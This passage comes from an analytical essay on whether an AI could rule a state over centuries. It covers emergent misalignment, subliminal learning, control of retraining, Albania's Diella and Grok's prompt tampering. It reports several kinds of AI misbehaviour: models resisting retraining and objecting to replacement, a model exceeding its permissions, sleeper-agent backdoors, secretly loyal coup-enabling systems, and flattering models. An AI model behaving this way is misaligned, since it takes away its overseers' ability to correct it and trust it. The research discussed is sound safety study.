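A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model behaved badly every time. If a model deceived in half of the test cases before training, a score of 0.425 means it deceived in about 71% of them afterwards.

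| Model | Average change over all behaviours | Change in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least, and size made no clear difference. But Qwen3.8-27B's near-perfect score may come from the training method. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Because Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, LoRA left an important part of 48 of its 64 layers untouched. Ministral's high score may also be misleading, since training made it less capable as well as less aligned. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

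Training on the same prompts with good answers caused almost no misalignment, which suggests that the harmful content caused the damage, not retraining itself. A state could therefore update its AI ruler more safely if it could guarantee the quality of the training data.

It would also need a thorough test afterwards. The open models that Domingues and colleagues had trained on insecure code gave, on average, no misaligned answers to the eight questions that researchers commonly use to detect emergent misalignment. Broader tests found that the same models had become more discriminatory, which engineers who relied on the eight questions alone would have missed.

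### Causes and repairs

The leading explanation is that a model learns about many characters from its original training text, including villains, and that harmful fine-tuning strengthens its tendency to act like the villains. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a pattern of internal activity that resembles a "toxic persona" and can push a model towards misalignment or away from it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) adjusted individual patterns of this kind in four open models. They could make well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and return misaligned models almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for the sources of these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

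The harm may also be partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helped predict how well it would answer that question afterwards. Engineers might use these responses to find an AI ruler's weak points before an update.

Emergent misalignment is often easy to reverse. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a small amount of further training on harmless data can undo it, even if the data has nothing to do with good behaviour. However, a little training can also remove the restored values. Some models in tests have acted to preserve their present values, so a misaligned ruler might resist being retrained.

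Other repairs fail when harmful training continues. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an earlier method that penalised a model for using misaligned patterns, but the model became misaligned by another route during a second pass through the same data. Blocking the relevant patterns completely still worked after a second pass. Domingues and colleagues also cite evidence that some repairs only hide the problem, leaving models that pass standard tests but misbehave when a particular cue appears.

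### What a successor learns from its predecessor

A successor model could take on its predecessor's traits if developers trained it on the predecessor's output. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this can happen even when the output seems unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may now say that it loves cats.

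*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) independently confirms subliminal learning but finds that its strength depends on the trait, the task and the model. A Ministral model showed no effect. But in tests by Domingues and colleagues, harmful fine-tuning changed Ministral-3-14B more than any other model tested, so resistance to one kind of influence may be little evidence of resistance to another.

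Nief and colleagues found that transmission disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of using LoRA, and weakened when LoRA trained too few or too many additional weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After it learned from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when given the same system prompt as during training, but in only 12.9% when given none. Transmission failed for Llama 3.1 students, and no student picked up a love of dolphins in any setting.

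*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for some of these failures. Engineers can often give a model a trait by adding a fixed pattern to its activations. Traits they could not produce this way, such as a love of raccoons or frogs, did not pass to students either. Part of the pattern is specific to each model, which would explain why a different kind of student learns less.

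*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that a student model can pick up a trait from a teacher built on a different original model, which early experiments had suggested was impossible. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favoured cats, a Qwen student named the cat as its favourite in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in only a few percent, but it had never done so in 1,000 answers before training. The paper also cites work in which traits passed between different families of models through ordinary language.

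If developers built an AI ruler's successor from a different original model and trained all its weights, hidden signals in numbers would probably have little effect. But they would more likely train it on the old ruler's laws, judgments and letters, which would teach it the old ruler's opinions openly. This training could help the case for AI rule, since a good ruler could educate its successor more thoroughly than Marcus Aurelius educated Commodus, but it could also pass on faults that nobody had noticed. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that related traits tend to transfer together, so developers who wanted one quality might get others with it.

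### From test runs to centuries

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that testers have no general way to distinguish drift from acceptable adaptation, such as a change of priorities after new intelligence arrives. The distinction would be even harder to make with an AI ruler, whose aims would be much vaguer than profit and whose country might change beyond recognition.

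Even with an agreed measure, the best results fall far short of what long rule requires. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 240 runs on the fund each tested it for ten quarters after the temporary phase, for a total of 600 simulated years without drift in its purchases. If the yearly risk of drift were constant, this would show with 95% confidence that the risk was below about 3/600, or 0.5%. That is roughly a hundred times the yearly risk that would be acceptable in a thousand-year ruler. The estimate is also much too optimistic, because the model made the same kind of decision every quarter and faced the same few kinds of pressure.

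More runs would lower the figure but would not turn it into a yearly risk for a government. A yearly rate is most useful when values change simply because time passes. Drift grew with time in some experiments, such as the coding tasks by Saebo and colleagues, but it usually depended on what happened to the model: a persuasive comment, a bad record to continue, a distressed user or harmful training data. An AI ruler's risk of drift would depend on how often such things happened to it, which nobody can estimate for the year 2500. Researchers could also reverse many of the changes, whereas the simple model of an undying ruler assumed that a ruler that turned bad stayed bad.

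For retraining, the risk per update matters more than the risk per year. If engineers updated an AI ruler every month for a thousand years, they would make 12,000 updates. For a 95% chance that none of them corrupted it, the risk from each could be at most about 1 in 234,000. The misalignment rates in these experiments are not estimates of that risk, because the researchers chose data that would cause harm. Domingues and colleagues' 96 harmless training runs are a better comparison, but there were too few of them. Even if none had corrupted a model, they would rule out only risks above about 3% per run.

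A failure in a short test is more informative than a success. GPT-4o mini drifted from its goal after 16 simulated quarters, and a state could reject it as a ruler on that evidence, without a longer test.

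## Who controls retraining and replacement

A state could reject a model that drifted from its goals only if somebody had the authority to do so. In the experiments on current models, every repair also came from outside the model. If an AI governed a country, the people who could reject or repair it would have power over it, and those people would grow old.

### The dilemma

The defender of an undying ruler therefore faces a dilemma:

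1. Either some people can retrain or replace the AI without its consent, or nobody can.
2. If some people can, they hold final power, and the succession objection applies to them.
3. If nobody can, the AI's first values are locked in, including any mistakes.

A committee could control an AI ruler without governing, though. If it retrained the AI once a century, the AI would settle taxes and treaties in between. But people can influence a ruler through a power they seldom use. The Praetorian Guard did not run the Roman empire, yet emperors paid it and feared it, and Chinese regents and eunuchs ruled in the names of emperors who kept the title. An AI that wanted to keep its aims would have a reason to please whoever could change them. Even after ninety years of good conduct, the committee could also pass to people who would misuse its power.

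Those people might also face fewer restraints than past rulers did. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, asks who controls those who control the AI. He argues that owners of capital have always depended on other people's work, and that capable AI and robots could end this dependence, leaving elites with little reason to keep democratic institutions. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic. If it happened, a bad person who inherited control of an AI ruler could be more dangerous than Commodus, who had to keep his soldiers and the Roman crowd content.

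Locking everyone out of retraining or replacing the ruler is also dangerous, because its subjects would have to hope that it noticed its own faults and wanted to correct them. Edmund Burke, in a line Carvalho uses as his epigraph, wrote in 1790 that a state needs some means of changing in order to preserve itself.

Control is a matter of degree, however. A state could allow changes but make them slow, or require many people to agree to them. Most proposed ways out of the dilemma are attempts to find a safe point between the two extremes.

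### The people behind Albania's AI minister

Albania's Diella is the best-known attempt to give an AI a place in government, though it is far from being a ruler. The national information agency, AKSHI, launched it in January 2025 as a chatbot to help people use the state's online services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would make public tenders completely free of corruption. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) quotes the avatar telling parliament that, unlike humans, it had no relatives to favour or friends to reward with contracts. This would be a real advantage, but the people who build and run such a system could still favour their own relatives and friends.

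In December 2025 a court put AKSHI's director and her deputy under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises an August 2026 report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP). Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. When OCCRP published its report, prosecutors had charged the director and her deputy but had not indicted them. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.

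Nobody has produced evidence that Diella itself helped to rig a contract. A story about a thieving AI minister came from a satirical Croatian website, and the speaker of Russia's lower house repeated it as fact, according to Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026). The same article reports a more serious worry: a legal scholar at King's College London asked whether Diella's makers could have set it up to let dubious contracts through. Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* explains that someone could favour certain bidders without leaving a trace by altering the program's code or slipping misleading examples into its training data. Corrupt officials would then need to control only one system instead of bribing many people.

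AKSHI, the agency that controls Diella, has already had a succession. It reports directly to Rama, as Anliker notes in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, and Rama has since installed a new director. In a speech published by the Albanian Council of Ministers, he praised the former director and said he hoped she would be cleared in the investigation. He also told the staff that if the lights in their building went out, Albania's public services would return to the stone age. 24 Ore's *OCCRP*, an Albanian account of the investigation, reports that about 95% of state services are available only online. That dependence would make the agency's systems hard to switch off.

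The public could not have told from Diella that the director had changed. Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that the avatar also kept its name, face and voice when it went from answering questions about documents to speaking as a minister. The face and voice belong to an actor, Anila Bisha, who is suing the government because she says she agreed to their use only in the chatbot. The government rejects her claim.

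In October 2026 Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a challenge by 39 opposition members of parliament to the decrees that made Rama responsible for Diella. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the judges described Diella as a software platform that has no legal personality and cannot act independently. They held that an official with the legal power to take an action remains responsible for it when it is taken through an AI. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that, in the court's view, institutions must be able to suspend such a system if someone might have manipulated its data. The ruling leaves final power with people but cannot guarantee that they will be honest.

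Rama said from the start that Diella would not make final decisions. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reported that a year after the appointment, Diella's role in tenders was still unclear, and the head of the procurement agency said officials had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. Diella's case therefore cannot show whether an AI would award contracts more honestly than people do, or whether officials would obey one that overruled them.

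### Changing the instructions instead of the weights

People can change how an AI behaves without retraining it, for example by editing its system prompt. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot run by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on X about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. The company promised to publish its prompts, require a review before employees could change them, and monitor Grok's replies around the clock.

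Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said the cause was a code update that was live for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model. Locking Grok's weights would not have prevented either incident. A state that wanted to protect an AI ruler from tampering would also have to guard its instructions, its memory and the information it received.

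The same month, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions, and so had looked for what the company or Musk might have said. If so, it deferred to its owner without being ordered to. An AI ruler might likewise work out who could replace it and start to favour them.

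Grok's failures were easy to catch because they happened in public, on a site with millions of readers. If someone changed an AI ruler's instructions so that it slightly favoured one region's firms or one party's judges, it might take years for anyone to tell the change from ordinary policy.

### Dividing the keys

A state could prevent one person from tampering with its ruler by dividing the power to make changes. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret key among *n* people. It uses a polynomial of degree *k* − 1 whose value at zero is the secret, and gives each person a different point on the curve. Any *k* points determine the polynomial and so reveal the secret, but *k* − 1 points reveal nothing about it.

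Suppose nine people hold keys to an AI ruler's weights, and each has a 30% chance of being bad, the same as for a new ruler in the simple model. If their characters are independent, the results depend on how many of them must agree to a change.

| Keys needed to change the AI | Chance that bad holders could corrupt a good AI | Chance that bad holders could block the repair of a bad AI |
|---|---|---|
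| 1 | 96% | 0.002% |
| 5 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 54% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 96% |

Requiring more keys protects a good ruler but entrenches a bad one, so choosing the number poses the same dilemma on a smaller scale. The risk of corruption also accumulates as keyholders die and are replaced. Over fifty generations of nine keyholders, the chance that at least one generation could corrupt the AI would be about 19% if a change needed seven keys, and more than 99% if it needed five. But if corruption did happen under the seven-key rule, the next generation would probably include enough bad keyholders to block a repair.

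Different actions could require different numbers of keys. Suppose any three of the nine holders could suspend the AI. Bad holders could then protect a bad ruler only if at least seven of the nine were bad, which has a 0.4% chance. There would be a 54% chance that at least three were bad, enough to suspend a good ruler out of malice. But the state could reverse a wrongful suspension by restarting the saved weights, if somebody could govern in the meantime.

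These figures all assume that the keyholders are independent. If they chose their own successors, they might become a closed class like the nobles of Venice, and nine keys would protect the public little better than one. It would probably be much safer for a parliament, a supreme court, an opposition party and a foreign ally to each appoint some of the holders. But that would be a system of checks and balances with an AI as its chief executive, and its safety would come from the institutions that held the keys, whether or not the AI was immortal.

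### Public votes and fixed terms

If every citizen had a say over changes to the AI, there would be no small group of keyholders to corrupt. This arrangement would also answer the succession objection better than any committee could because, as Hobbes pointed out, an assembly of the whole people never dies. Voters come and go a few at a time, so a bad successor could never inherit all their power at once.

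Citizens voting on whether to retrain an AI ruler could not inspect its values, because nobody can read a model's values directly from its weights. They would have to vote on a description of the proposed retraining, and the engineers who carried it out might do something different, by mistake or on purpose. The ruler could also mislead voters if it controlled what they heard about its record.

Popular approval can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, using a new training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people and endorsed bad plans. It had done well in trials with users, although some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. People give much less thought to rating one pleasant answer than to voting in a referendum, but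 an AI that needed public approval to avoid retraining would have the same incentive to flatter.

Voters can better judge how a ruler has governed than how engineers should rebuild it. This favours a vote on whether to keep the ruler, perhaps at the end of a fixed term. In the simple model, a non-renewable term would do no better than death, leaving the share of time under good rule at 70%. If voters renewed the terms of nine in ten good rulers but only half of the bad ones, that share would rise to about 92%, ignoring drift.

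Regular terms would also give the state practice in replacing its ruler. A procedure unused for two centuries might fail when people needed it, and nobody alive would know how to carry it out. But every replacement would need a new model, and its builders would greatly influence what the voters could choose.

### A ruler that approves its own changes

The AI could also have a veto over its own retraining, so that a good ruler could refuse if bad keyholders tried to make it crueller. If it valued honesty and fairness, it might still accept evidence that it had misunderstood what fairness required, and ask its engineers to correct the mistake.

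But a bad ruler could use the same veto to refuse repair. Requiring people to agree as well would not help, because either side could still block a change. The ruler, whose character is in doubt, would hold its veto permanently.

A more promising version would let the ruler refuse retraining but not shutdown. The keyholders could still end a good reign, but that would be hard to hide, and they could not secretly retrain a trusted ruler to serve their own purposes. Anthropic asks more of its own models. Under the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the model may object to instructions it considers wrong, but may not use deception or sabotage to resist legitimate correction, which includes retraining as well as shutdown.

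Separating the two powers would reduce the danger but not remove it. Someone would have to supply another ruler after a shutdown. Bad keyholders who could not corrupt the old model could then order a new one that suited them.

### Hidden loyalties

Keys, votes and vetoes govern what happens after an AI takes office, so they offer little protection against a loyalty trained into it earlier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* how the head of an AI company, or a few insiders, could train systems to be secretly loyal to them while seeming to serve everyone. Such a system could pass its tests, wait until the state had put it in charge of enough weapons or infrastructure, and then help the people it secretly served to seize power. If AI systems did most of the work of building new ones, they could pass the loyalty on to later generations.

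*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that simpler kinds of hidden behaviour can survive safety training. The researchers deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, an artificial trigger. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against prompts that provoked it taught some models to hide it better. A loyalty to one person would involve many kinds of decisions, which might make it harder to train into a model but also harder for testers to recognise.

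*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only converse with the model failed. Citizens who could only talk to their ruler would be in the same position as the team that failed, so they would have to rely on auditors with deeper access, who could be bribed or replaced.

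Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, strong security against tampering, and rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup even if their own developer's leaders ask. They also want several institutions to have access to the most powerful capabilities, so that one group cannot use them alone. These measures would work best before an AI took power, while courts and rival companies could still enforce them.

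If an AI ruler were secretly loyal to one person, the succession objection would return. When that person died, the AI might start to serve an heir the public did not know about. Or it might keep carrying out the dead person's wishes, and its subjects would have a hidden ruler whose values could no longer change.

### How short a model's reign is

A program that could run forever may still be used only briefly, because the company that controls it can replace it. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

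The episode shows that a company can bring back an old model quickly and that users can influence the decision. But users had no right to a vote, and OpenAI made the final choice both times. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to listen, because dissatisfied customers could move to a competitor. An unchecked ruler would not have that reason, because its subjects could not switch to another ruler.

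Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its public models would make a similar restoration possible for much longer, but a model's return would still depend on the people who removed it. The company has also promised to interview models before retirement and record any preferences they express about later models, but it has not promised to act on those preferences.

GPT-4o spent about 21 months in ChatGPT, including the few days' interruption, and Claude Opus 3 was retired after about 22 months. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) found that a model stays at the top of its capabilities index, which combines results from many tests, for a median of only about seven weeks. Companies often keep models in service after they lose the lead, because older models are cheaper or more familiar.

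Suppose a state replaced its AI ruler every 21 months and each new AI had a 70% chance of being good. The first bad one would arrive after about six years on average, compared with 67 years for the line of human rulers in the simple model. If the state always installed the leading AI and each stayed in the lead for seven weeks, the average wait would be about 23 weeks. A government might well be more patient than a technology company. But if a rival state had a far more capable AI, keeping a trusted old ruler could look reckless, and the pressure to replace it would be strongest when AI was improving fastest.

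A newer model can also be worse at staying within its authority, which is what matters most. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. This fault is serious even in an assistant, and it could be disastrous in a ruler with the power of a state.

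The decision also shows an advantage that AI succession could have over hereditary monarchy. Rome needed a new emperor as soon as Marcus Aurelius died. OpenAI could delay GPT-6.1 Astra because earlier models still worked, and a state could likewise keep its present ruler until a successor passed every test. But this would help only if the present ruler remained good, the tests detected any fault in the successor, and the people in charge accepted the drawbacks of waiting, as OpenAI did.

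### When a model helps to build its heir

AI systems are beginning to do some of the work of developing their successors. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. The exact figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It measures who leads research tasks, not who decides what kind of model to build or whether to release it.

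A model could strongly influence the choice of its successor without having the authority to make that choice. It might select the training data, write the tests, grade a hundred candidates and send its supervisors a summary of the best three. The supervisors would make the final decision, but only among candidates the model had already approved. A pope has comparable influence when he appoints the cardinals who will elect his successor, although he cannot grade the candidates for them.

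The model might also favour candidates that resembled it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models tended to score their own summaries higher than human judges thought they deserved. This bias could affect the succession without the incumbent planning it, and a successor could pick up the incumbent's traits from training data that seemed unrelated to them. Claude Opus 4's objections to being replaced suggest that some models might also favour a like-minded successor on purpose.

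A good incumbent's involvement could be valuable because it could examine thousands of candidates in situations that no human tutor could arrange for a prince, and it would have no son to promote. But each model in the line would have to choose well, and at one replacement every 21 months there would be about 571 handovers in a thousand years. Even if a good model chose a good heir 99% of the time, the chance of an unbroken line of good models would be about 0.3%. To raise that chance to 95%, the risk of a bad choice at each handover could be no more than about 1 in 11,000. The first failure would be very hard to reverse if a bad model chose bad heirs with similar skill.

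A state could reduce this danger by having people, or models from unrelated developers, write the tests and keep them secret from the incumbent. That would become harder as the work outgrew what human supervisors could check themselves. They might still sign the approval for every new model, much as the Roman senate granted each new emperor his powers after others had chosen him.
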